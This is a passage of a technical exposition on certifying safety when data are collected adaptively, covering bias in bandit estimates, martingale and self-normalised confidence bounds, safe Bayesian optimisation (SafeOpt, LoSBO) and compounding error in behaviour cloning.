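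In this example, the size of the bias is proportional to how often a first outcome decides where the third trial goes. A's first outcome decides this whenever B's was harmless, which happens 90% of the time. B's first outcome decides it only when A's did harm, which happens 10% of the time, so B's bias is a ninth of A's.

Shin and colleagues prove more generally that pulling good-looking actions more often lowers their sample means, while stopping on a good result or choosing the best-looking action raises the reported mean. The lil'UCB algorithm combines all three, since it samples adaptively, stops when one action has received most of the pulls, and reports that action. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported action's sample mean is always too high on average. They warn that practitioners could take false comfort from the result of Nie and colleagues, which covers a fixed action at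 a fixed time.

### Ordinary confidence intervals on bandit data

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the error of an average over many independent draws is approximately normal.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) tested this interval on simulated bandit data with two actions and normally distributed outcomes. The agent kept its action probabilities fixed within each of 25 batches and updated them between batches, as a health app might if it updated its policy weekly for all users. The updates used Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. The simulation kept these probabilities between 5% and 95%. When the actions' mean outcomes were nearly equal relative to the noise, the intervals for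 their difference contained the true difference less than 95% of the time. The simulation used the true variance, so a poor variance estimate did not cause this.

If the actions are equally good, the observed difference between them after the first batch is z standard errors, where z is approximately standard normal whatever the batch size. Thompson sampling then picks the leading action with a probability close to the chance that a standard normal variable falls below |z|. Across repeated experiments, the probability of picking a given action is therefore spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, apart from the 5% and 95% limits, and larger batches don't make it settle. The final average mixes early and late outcomes in proportions that depend on the early noise, so it isn't normally distributed. If one action is better, z grows with the batch size, the probability settles, and the normal approximation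 becomes accurate.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but Zhang and colleagues show that, for any batch size, the approximation is poor at some non-zero difference between the arms.

Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models*, found similar behaviour without batches. In each of 4,000 runs, an agent made 1,000 pulls, choosing between two identical actions. It picked the action that looked best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Across runs, each action's share of the pulls clustered around two separate values rather than settling near one half. In a related simulated trial with 1,000 patients, normal-theory intervals again missed their stated coverage.

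### How large the bias is

For a different family of algorithms, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus f/√n to the average of an action with n pulls, and then pick the action with the highest total. The best-known version, UCB1, uses f = √(2 ln T) after T steps. If m actions tie for best, the error of each one's sample mean, measured in standard errors, has an average of about

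−(σ/f)(1 − 1/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. For an action that is worse than the best, the factor 1 − 1/m becomes 1, but such an action has few pulls, so its wide standard error matters more than its bias. For a single best action the bias is negligible.

With three tied actions, 1,000 steps and σ = 0.99, a test designed to have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an action worse than a stated value makes that error 6.8% of the time. Halving the 1.8-point excess would take about a trillion steps, because f grows only like √(ln T).

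If the outcome measures freedom from harm, the inflated error rate is the rate of wrongly declaring an action too dangerous. The same formula gives an error rate of only about 3.2% for wrongly declaring it safe. So for an action named in advance, the bias under UCB1 favours caution. In a two-sided interval, the two errors cancel to leading order. The calculation assumes normally distributed outcomes, which a record of rare harms doesn't resemble, and it does not cover an action picked for its good results.

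More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret, the total outcome lost by not always using the best action. Wang and colleagues show that regret grows like f², while the bias shrinks like 1/f. Here regret is extra harm, so an operator who wants to halve the bias has to accept about four times as much extra harm.

### Estimating each batch separately

Zhang and colleagues' repair uses the fact that the probability of picking each action is fixed within a batch. They compute the difference between the two sample means in each batch, Δ̂ₜ, standardise it with that batch's own counts, and combine the T batches:

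(1/√T) Σₜ √(Nₜ,₀Nₜ,₁/(nσ²)) (Δ̂ₜ − Δ).

Here n is the batch size, Nₜ,₀ and Nₜ,₁ are the numbers of pulls of the two actions in batch t, and Δ is the true difference between the actions. Given the earlier batches, each standardised term is approximately standard normal, whatever probability the agent used to select actions in that batch. The combined statistic is therefore also approximately standard normal, even if Δ = 0.

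In simulations with batches of 25 and up to about 300 pulls, this method controlled false positives more reliably than a competing estimator that reweights the outcomes. From about 500 pulls, the competing estimator was also reliable and slightly better at detecting real differences. The batched method also remains valid when both actions get better or worse over time, as long as the difference between them stays the same.

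*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends the reweighting approach to a wide class of models. With two actions, an outcome from an action that had probability π gets the weight √(0.5/π). A step contributes to that action's estimate with probability π, and its squared weight is 0.5/π, so the expected contribution to the variance is 0.5σ² at every step, even as the agent's probabilities change. The method requires the action probabilities to be known and above zero, which rules out UCB algorithms because they pick one action with certainty.

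These methods give approximate coverage that becomes exact only as the data grow, but a safety certificate has to hold for the data at hand. The approximation is worse when harm is rare. If both actions do harm 1% of the time, 78% of batches of 25 contain no harm at all. The estimated variance in such a batch is zero, so the statistic cannot be computed. The batched method compares two actions, so it might show that a new action does less harm than the current one, but not that the new action's harm rate is below 1%.

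### The martingale argument

A finite-sample guarantee is available because the agent can choose what to sample but cannot choose how the draw turns out.

The argument uses a filtration to define "the past" precisely. A filtration is a growing record F₁, F₂, …, where Fₜ contains every action and outcome up to step t, along with any random numbers the agent used to choose its actions. A martingale difference is a random term Dₜ with E[Dₜ | Fₜ₋₁] = 0.

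Let Lₜ be the loss at step t, between 0 and 1, and let μₖ be the harm rate of action k. If the agent picks action k at step t, then Lₜ − μₖ has mean zero given the past and the choice, however the agent chose, because the loss is a fresh draw for that action. The terms Dₜ = Lₜ − (harm rate of the action taken at step t) are therefore martingale differences, even though how often the agent takes each action depends on earlier outcomes.

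The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to such terms. The proof changes only the step that used independence.

1. Consider E[exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] and condition on the record up to step n − 1. The first n − 1 terms are then known numbers and come out as a factor.
2. Bound what is left, E[exp(λDₙ) | Fₙ₋₁]. For a term with mean zero whose range has length 1, it is at most exp(λ²/8).
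3. Repeat for step n − 1, then n − 2, and so on. The whole expression is at most exp(nλ²/8).
4. Apply Markov's inequality as before and set λ = 4t.

The same argument works for −D₁, …, −Dₙ, so

P(average harm rate of the actions taken − observed harm rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, so adaptive choice does not widen the margin when n is fixed. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the margin is again 3.9 percentage points.

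But this certificate covers the mixture of actions the agent took while learning, so an operator can use it to judge how risky the learning period was. To deploy one action afterwards, the operator needs a bound on that action's own harm rate.

### When the number of pulls is random

A bound for a single action must hold even though the action's number of pulls, N, depends on the data. Applying Azuma–Hoeffding to the whole run gives a valid but weak bound. If the agent pulled an action 100 times in 10,000 steps, the margin on that action's total loss is about 122. Dividing by the 100 pulls gives a margin on its harm rate of more than 100 percentage points.

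Hoeffding's formula is invalid if the number of pulls, N, was not fixed in advance, because the agent may stop when the average is misleading. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a sum of n independent errors with standard deviation σ repeatedly reaches distances of about σ√(2n ln ln n) from its mean, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. An agent that recalculates the fixed-n margin after every pull is therefore certain, if it continues long enough, to get a margin that excludes the true harm rate.

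A tester who wants to stop whenever the data look convincing can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains how this differs from an ordinary confidence interval by the position of the words "for every t". In the ordinary guarantee they come before the probability, so the 1 − δ bound applies to each t separately, while in a confidence sequence they come inside it, so the bound applies to all t at once.

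*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives a bound of this kind whose width depends on N itself. For one action with losses between 0 and 1, let S be twice the sum of Lₜ − μₖ over the pulls of that action.

1. For any number λ, define M(λ) = exp(λS − λ²N/2). It starts at 1. Each pull multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, and steps on which the agent picks another action leave it unchanged.
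2. The best λ would depend on the final N, which nobody knows in advance. So average M(λ) over a standard normal λ. The result is M = exp(S²/(2(1 + N))) / √(1 + N), whose expected value is also at most 1 whenever the agent stops.
3. Stop at the first moment when M exceeds 1/δ. By Markov's inequality, the chance that such a moment ever comes is at most δ (a case of Ville's inequality).

Solving M ≤ 1/δ for S gives, for all times at once and with probability at least 1 − δ,

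|observed harm rate − μₖ| ≤ (1/(2N)) √(2(1 + N) ln(√(1 + N)/δ)).

The bound is self-normalised because it compares the accumulated error with its own random scale, 1 + N. The published version for bandits has an extra 1 under the square root, which comes from a rough estimate of a logarithm and widens the margin slightly.

Replacing δ by δ/K makes the bounds hold for all K actions at once and at every moment, so they also hold for the action that looks safest when the tester decides to stop. This solves the selection problem as well as the problem of the random count. The original theorem is more general, and under it results from one action can be used in estimates for similar ones. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses related bounds for Gaussian-process models.

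The table compares the margins after 1,000 pulls with δ = 0.05. They all allow for errors in both directions, so Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 points here rather than 3.9.

| Method | What it allows | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | One action, number of pulls fixed in advance | 4.3 |
| Self-normalised | One action, any number of pulls | 5.7 |
| Self-normalised, K = 10 | Best-looking of ten actions, any number of pulls | 6.6 |
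| Azuma–Hoeffding with a separate allowance for each possible count | One action, at most 1,000 steps | 7.3 |
| Normal approximation at a 1% harm rate | One action, fixed number, approximate only | 0.6 |

A tester needs about 1,830 pulls instead of 1,000 to get the self-normalised margin down to 4.3 points. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences whose width shrinks at the rate set by the law of the iterated logarithm, which no method valid at all times can beat. This replaces the ln N in the self-normalised bound with something closer to ln ln N. One of the paper's bounds also adapts to the observed variance, which matters more when harm is rare, because at a 1% harm rate the variance is about a twenty-fifth of what Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

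A record with no harmful outcomes needs no correction for the random number of pulls. The outcomes of an action's pulls can be treated as a list fixed in advance, with the agent revealing the next entry each time it picks the action. If the harm rate is above 1%, the first 299 entries are all harmless with probability below 5%, whatever the agent does with its other actions. A tester who certifies a harm rate of at most 1% when an action's first 299 pulls are all harmless is therefore wrong with probability below 5%.

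Choosing among several actions still requires more data. In the first section, testing twenty candidate policies with 299 runs each gave a 64% chance of at least one false certificate. Replacing δ with δ/20 raises the requirement to 597 clean runs per candidate and brings the chance of any false certificate back to at most 5%.

### The price in statistical power

Guarantees that hold for every sample size and every stopping rule make it hard to detect real differences. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared the self-normalised bound with several asymptotic methods in simulations and found that the bound had very low power. Their test declared two actions different only if the two intervals did not overlap.

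Suppose, as a simplified case, that an experiment has 625 pulls split equally between two actions whose true means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. A normal test at the 5% level detects the difference about 88% of the time. The self-normalised intervals detect it about 1% of the time, because the observed difference has to exceed 0.43 standard deviations. Some of this loss of power comes from requiring a separate interval for each action instead of bounding the difference directly.

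Deshpande and colleagues also found that intervals from concentration inequalities were conservative. In their simulated trial, these intervals covered the true value nearly 100% of the time, whatever confidence level they chose. Their own method adds a correction to each estimate, with weights that depend only on which actions the agent took. The correction removes most of the bias but increases the variance. The resulting intervals were wider than the faulty ones based on a normal approximation, but often narrower than those from concentration inequalities.

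*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces an intermediate option, the asymptotic confidence sequence. The sequence allows continuous monitoring, and its width scales with the variance of the data as in the central limit theorem, but its coverage is only approximate at any finite sample size.

The asymptotic methods are usually the sensible choice for a scientist who wants to know which teaching method works better. The errors matter differently for a safety certificate, because low power leads the tester to withhold approval from some safe actions or run more trials, while poor coverage leads the tester to approve dangerous ones. Zhang, Janson and Murphy's 2021 paper points out that if an interval is not uniformly valid, at every sample size there is some environment in which its coverage falls short by at least a fixed amount. A tester who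 doesn't know the environment cannot fix this by waiting for more data.

### The assumption that the repair needs

The martingale argument works because action k has the same average outcome, μₖ, whenever the agent takes it and whatever policy the agent is following. Learning changes how often the agent takes action k, but not μₖ. Evidence from the learning period therefore carries over to deployment. For example, a drug with a 1% chance of harming a patient early in a trial has the same chance of harming a similar patient later, even if the trial's assignment rule has changed.

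The foggy-camera robot violates this assumption with a single action because its chance of harm at the next step depends on whether the camera is foggy now. The loss minus the long-run rate of 1% is therefore not a martingale difference.

Azuma–Hoeffding still applies to the robot if each loss is compared with its probability given the past, instead of with the long-run rate. After 1,000 steps without a loss, it certifies with 95% confidence that these probabilities averaged at most 3.9%. The actual average was about 0.01%, because the camera was clear throughout. The certificate correctly bounds the robot's risk during the test, but it does not bound the risk once fog sets in.

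## Safe Bayesian optimisation: a guarantee lost in implementation

The bandit bounds in the previous section require many pulls of every action that a tester wants to certify. An engineer tuning a drone's controller cannot test every setting many times, because there are thousands of them and a single bad one can crash the drone. Safe Bayesian optimisation certifies untried settings by assuming that similar settings perform similarly. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, has a safety proof that allows for adaptively chosen data, but published implementations have replaced the number the proof depends on with a small constant.

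*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where no pattern may cause pain. Let f(x) be the average performance of setting x and h the lowest acceptable average. A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h. SafeOpt's certificate is stricter than the earlier ones, which allow a small harm rate. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm ever tries is safe. Because f is an average, a single noisy result at a safe setting can still fall below h.

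### Predicting the performance of untried settings

SafeOpt makes its predictions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two settings are related. The squared exponential kernel, for example, is exp(−s²/(2ℓ²)), where s is the distance between the settings and ℓ is a length scale that the user chooses. After t tests with results y, the prediction for setting x has the mean and variance

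μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the tested settings, K contains the kernel values between the tested settings themselves, and λ is the noise variance the user assumes.

Suppose the engineer tests a gain of 5 and the drone scores 2, with ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01. At a gain of 5, the predicted mean is 1.98 and the deviation σ is 0.10. At a gain of 6, the mean is 1.20 and the deviation is 0.80. At a gain of 8, the test has almost no influence, so the mean and deviation stay near their pre-test values of 0 and 1.

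### How SafeOpt chooses the next test

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f can change from one setting to the next. It starts from a few settings that the user already knows are safe and repeats five steps.

1. For every setting, compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β is a scaling factor, and intersect it with the earlier intervals for that setting. Call its ends l(x) and u(x).
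2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two.
3. Find the expanders. These are safe settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true performance were as high as u(x).
4. Find the maximisers, the safe settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the best l(x) in the safe set. Any of them could still be the best safe setting.
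5. Test the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

For the drone, let h = 1 and L = 1. With β = 2, the lower bound at a gain of 5 is 1.78, which is 0.78 above the threshold, so SafeOpt certifies all gains from 4.22 to 5.78. With β = 11, the lower bound is 0.89, which is below the threshold, so the test certifies no new gains and the engineer has to repeat it before moving on. If β is too small, the certified range can include dangerous gains.

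### The theorem and the size of the scaling factor

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe under four assumptions:

- The starting set contains at least one setting, and all its settings are safe.
- f has the known Lipschitz constant L.
- The noise averages zero given everything that came before, and never exceeds a known size.
- f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with a norm of at most B.

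The RKHS is a family of functions built from the kernel. Its basic members are sums of bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and the norm of such a sum is √(ΣᵢΣⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)). With the squared exponential kernel, one bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 14. Among functions of the same height, those with more or sharper wiggles have larger norms. The bound B on the norm of f therefore limits how tall and wiggly f can be.

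Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one whose value is within a chosen ε of the best it could safely reach. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The probability is over the noise in the results, since the function f is fixed and the Gaussian process is used only to calculate the intervals.

The proof requires the intervals to contain f at all settings and all times at once. For this, Sui and colleagues multiply the deviation by √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), a factor taken from earlier work. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, later proved that a much smaller one is enough:

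βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R measures the size of the noise. The factor is valid if the noise stays within ±R, and it remains valid when the algorithm chooses each setting based on earlier results.

γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most that t noisy observations could reveal about f if f were a draw from the Gaussian process. It is the maximum of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of t settings. With only one setting and λ = 1, the determinant after N tests is 1 + N, so the information gain is ln √(1 + N), the same logarithm that appeared in the self-normalised bound for a single bandit action. With many settings, γₜ plays the same role but grows faster because there is more to learn. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, it grows like (ln t)^(d+1). For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the known bounds grow like a power of t.

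If the norm is at most 10, the noise stays within ±1, γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and t = 20, the original factor is about 812 and Chowdhury and Gopalan's is 14.6. Narrowing the interval at one setting to ±1 would take about 659,000 tests of that setting with the first factor and about 210 with the second, even if neither factor grew during testing. With a factor of 2, it would take three tests.

### What implementations use instead

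Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid factor β. They list published work that keeps β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, including an early study of quadrotor drones by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause that used 2. In a longer paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended the theory to several safety limits separate from performance, since a controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot dangerously.

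A constant of 2 gives roughly a 95% interval, but only for one setting at one moment, and only if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Users also cannot tune the constant by trial and error, because an error would show up as an accident.

To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on them with β = 2. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.62%) tried at least one unsafe setting. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%. Each run in the main comparison had 20 tests. The table gives the results for several versions of the algorithm. The three middle rows use a valid formula for β with δ = 0.01 and different values for the norm bound B. The last row is an alternative explained later in this section.

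| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

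Final performance is the share of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's maximum that the algorithm closed. With the correct norm, none of the 10,000 runs on each function violated the safety threshold. By the clean-record formula, this supports a violation rate of at most 0.03% for a given function, far below the 1% the certificate allows. But almost a third of the runs never started. A developer who compares only final performance would prefer β = 2.

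Fiedler and colleagues also tested the interval with β = 2 without adaptive sampling. They drew 100 inputs at random and checked whether the interval contained the whole function. It did not in about 27% of the data sets, so adaptive sampling cannot be the only cause of failure. The failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

The missing norm bound probably explains much of this. The inputs came from the range 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from any data, the predicted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the interval is ±2 regardless of the noise. A function with a norm of 10 can reach 10 there, and if it exceeds 2, the interval fails for every data set. The missing norm bound probably also explains much of the factor in the main comparison, where the noise was so small that all the other terms of the valid formula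 added less than 1.5 to the norm bound of 10. A constant of 2 was therefore too small mainly because it ignored the norm, and it would have been too small for a fixed list of tests as well.

### The proven price of adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling has a cost of its own, which matters more when the noise is large or the tests are many. If a user fixes all n settings before seeing any results, the required factor for typical kernels is of the order

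B + (R/√λ)√(d ln n + ln(1/δ)).

When settings are chosen adaptively, the proofs replace d ln n with the information gain γₙ, which can be much larger. In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked whether this difference was real or came from a weakness in the proofs, and they expected better proofs to remove it.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved in November that no proof can remove it for every kernel. They built a kernel for functions of two inputs, a and b, by adding a linear kernel in a to a periodic one in b. The true function is a simple slope, f = −Ba. Their sampling rule works as follows:

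1. Fix all the values of b in advance. They pass through the same equally spaced positions 20 times and then stay at 0.
2. At each step, compute the errors in all the earlier results. The rule can do this exactly because it is built for this particular slope.
3. Set the next a to a weighted sum of those errors, cut off at −1 and 1.

This lines up the inputs with the earlier noise, so the regression fits part of the noise as slope. Hu and Simchi-Levi chose the point a = 1, b = 0 before any data arrived. For large n, the prediction there is wrong by at least a constant times B + (R/√λ)√γₙ deviations with probability at least 6/11. Any factor that grows more slowly than √γₙ will therefore eventually give intervals that miss the true value more than half the time for this kernel.

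The periodic part has a smoothness parameter s, and √γₙ grows like n^(1/(4s)). With s = 1, going from 100 to a million observations multiplies √γₙ by about 10, but multiplies √(ln n), which applies to fixed designs, by only 1.7.

The result concerns the worst kernel and the worst sampling rule, and it does not show that SafeOpt's own choices do this much damage. SafeOpt favours settings with wide intervals, and σ² depends only on the test locations, not on the results. Past noise therefore influences the next test mainly by changing which settings count as safe, as expanders or as maximisers. The proof also covers only intervals of the form "mean plus or minus a factor times the deviation". The question remains open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which practitioners normally use. Until someone answers it, a user who drops the information gain from the formula has no proof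 of safety for adaptively chosen tests, even if the norm bound is correct.

An agent can avoid the extra width by sampling in batches. If it chooses every setting in a batch before seeing any of that batch's results, it can apply the fixed-design bound within the batch. According to Vakili and colleagues, this requires resetting the Gaussian process at the start of each batch, so the intervals cannot use data from earlier batches.

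### A smoothness bound that users cannot check

The corrected algorithm needs a value for B, but no amount of data can guarantee that the value is large enough. If a nonzero function in the RKHS is zero at every setting tested so far, adding a multiple of it to f leaves the values at those settings unchanged, and a large enough multiple makes the norm of the sum as large as one likes. Test results can therefore give only a lower bound on the norm. For example, under the kernels used here, a function that reaches a height of 10 must have a norm of at least 10.

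Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps intuition, but an engineer can't use it to work out whether the norm for a particular drone is 5 or 50.

An error in either direction is costly. As the table shows, an assumed norm of a quarter of the true value led to violations in 13% of runs on the worst function, and doubling the norm more than doubled the share of runs that never started. The kernel's length scale matters too. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, the "valid" algorithm broke the limit in roughly one run in ten. (They report 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% for the worst function. These cannot both be right, but either is far above 1%.)

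Recent work on more complex agents still relies on a known norm bound B. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many random models of a robot's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accept only policies that satisfy the safety constraint in all of them. Their intervals use Chowdhury and Gopalan's factor. The proof requires at least one of the random models to be close to the true dynamics, and the number needed to ensure this grows exponentially with B². For a robot with four state variables, B = 3 and 99% confidence, their formula requires at least 300 million models. They report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their experiment with a real toy-sized race car replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

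### Relying on a limit to the slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), takes the norm out of the safety argument. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the noise. After a test at x with result y, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The guarantee follows because the true value at x is at least y − E and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee is certain, so δ is zero. The algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to test next, so the user can tune β freely, since a bad value slows the search without making it unsafe.

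SafeOpt's original theorem already assumed a Lipschitz constant and bounded noise, so LoSBO's safety guarantee removes assumptions without adding any. However, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting. In the experiments, LoSBO had no safety violations, almost always started exploring, and reached the highest final performance.

In those experiments, however, Fiedler and colleagues gave LoSBO correct inputs. They calculated L from the true function, with a 10% margin, and generated noise within a known range. In the same series they also tested wrong settings, but only for the kernel and its length scale, which LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on. Those tests therefore don't show what happens when L or E is too small.

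Normal noise has no upper limit, so no finite E is strictly valid. If a user sets E to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 20 results is too high by more than E is 2.7%. A user who accepts a failure probability δ can choose E to match it. For 20 tests and δ = 0.01, 3.9 standard deviations is enough. Adaptive sampling does not require a larger E, because each result has fresh noise whichever setting the algorithm picked. But LoSBO never averages results, so it can expand the safe set only when a single result exceeds h + E, which may rarely happen if the noise is large.

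Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection holds if L must be estimated from data, because a steep spike between two tested settings would not show up in the results. But a slope has a physical meaning, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They leave it to practitioners to judge whether that is possible in a given case.

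In some systems, L is known to be very large at the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if a = 0.9999, and has grown to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. L would have to be above 100 million to cover this change, and LoSBO could then hardly move from its starting point. The norm is also very large here, so SafeOpt would have the same difficulty.

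### Estimating the norm from simulated functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the search. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions with known norms that agree with the results so far, up to noise. It discards roughly the 80 largest norms and uses the largest that remains as B, unless an earlier step or a neural network's estimate gave a higher value. As the data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate settles.

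The theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence over the random functions, that this B is at least the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. With δ = 0.01 for the intervals, the whole search is then safe with a probability of at least 89%. The 11% allowance for failure is much larger than the 1% in the SafeOpt experiments, and 10 of those 11 percentage points come from the norm estimate.

This guarantee requires the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions to be independent draws from the same distribution. The reasoning resembles conformal prediction, except that the calibration data are functions generated by the user's program. If real drones have sharper limits than the program tends to generate, the true norm will rank near the top more often than the theorem allows. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption implies access to nature's distribution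 of functions, which nobody has, and that it amounts to a prior belief about f. An earlier version from 2024 assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions exceeds the true norm. It included a guarantee for the norm estimate but no proof that the search was safe.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, well within the 10% allowance. However, Tokmak and colleagues built these functions from randomly placed bumps, much as the algorithm builds its simulated ones, so the test provides little evidence about functions of a different kind.

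The version used in most experiments also estimates a separate norm for each of many small regions around the tested settings. This allows faster progress, because the norm is often largest in the unsafe parts that the search never enters. But the theorem then applies to each region separately. A search with dozens of regions, each with a 10% chance of an underestimate, could be unsafe more than 11% of the time, and the proof does not add up these chances.

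The algorithm also tuned two controller parameters on a real pendulum over 30 tests, all of them safe. The tests were not independent, because each one determined which settings the algorithm would try next. Together they count as one safe run of the algorithm, from which we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of such runs would break the limit.

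## Imitation learning: low error on the expert's data, high error on the learner's

In the bandit and drone examples, an action had the same average outcome whichever policy chose it, so old data stayed relevant when the policy changed. This is no longer true when an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. A cart that has drifted to the edge of a path has to steer from a position a better driver would not have reached. Imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert, is a well-studied example of this policy-induced shift. Even if a tester correctly certifies that the learner rarely errs in the expert's situations, the learner can do about fifty times as much harm as one would predict from that error rate.

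### Behaviour cloning

In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, a developer records the states an expert meets and the action the expert takes in each, then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Suppose a cart learns to follow a path by copying a human driver, who steers left, right or straight ahead at each of T steps. Let ε be the probability that the cart's choice differs from the driver's in a state drawn at random from the driver's trips.

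A tester can certify ε with the methods for independent data. The tester takes 2,995 recorded trips that the developer did not use for training, picks one random state from each, and compares the cart's choice with the driver's. If they always agree, the clean-record formula gives ε ≤ 0.1% with 95% confidence. The bound is valid because the trips are independent and the policy is fixed. If the cart met the same distribution of states when driving itself, this would mean at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected mistakes on a trip of 100 steps.

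But that figure depends on the cart staying in states the driver visited, and its first mistake can take it to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's total error can then grow with T² instead of T.

Suppose that one wrong turn takes the cart off the path and that each step off the path costs 1. The recorded trips never left the path, so they contain no example of getting back, and the cart stays off. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this argument to explain the quadratic growth:

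1. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
2. The cart then spends T − t + 1 steps off the path, counting the step of the mistake.
3. Multiplying the two and adding over all t gives an expected cost of T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε, which is close to εT²/2 when Tε is small.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, about 9.5% of trips contain a mistake, and a trip with a mistake loses 51 steps on average. The expected loss is therefore 4.9 steps per trip, not 0.1.

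| Steps per trip (T) | Cost if each mistake affects one step (Tε) | Cost if the cart never recovers | General upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The last column shows the maximum amount by which a cloned policy's expected cost can exceed the expert's when each step's cost is between 0 and 1.

The tester can get a much better certificate from the same 2,995 trips by comparing the cart's choice with the driver's at every step of each trip. Until their first disagreement, the cart and the driver take the same actions and so meet the same states. If η is the probability that they disagree anywhere on a trip, the cart's expected cost exceeds the driver's by at most Tη. Complete agreement on all 2,995 trips gives η ≤ 0.1%, so the extra cost is at most 0.1. But this test is much harder to pass. A cart with ε = 0.001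 disagrees with the driver somewhere on about one trip in ten, so it would almost certainly fail.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

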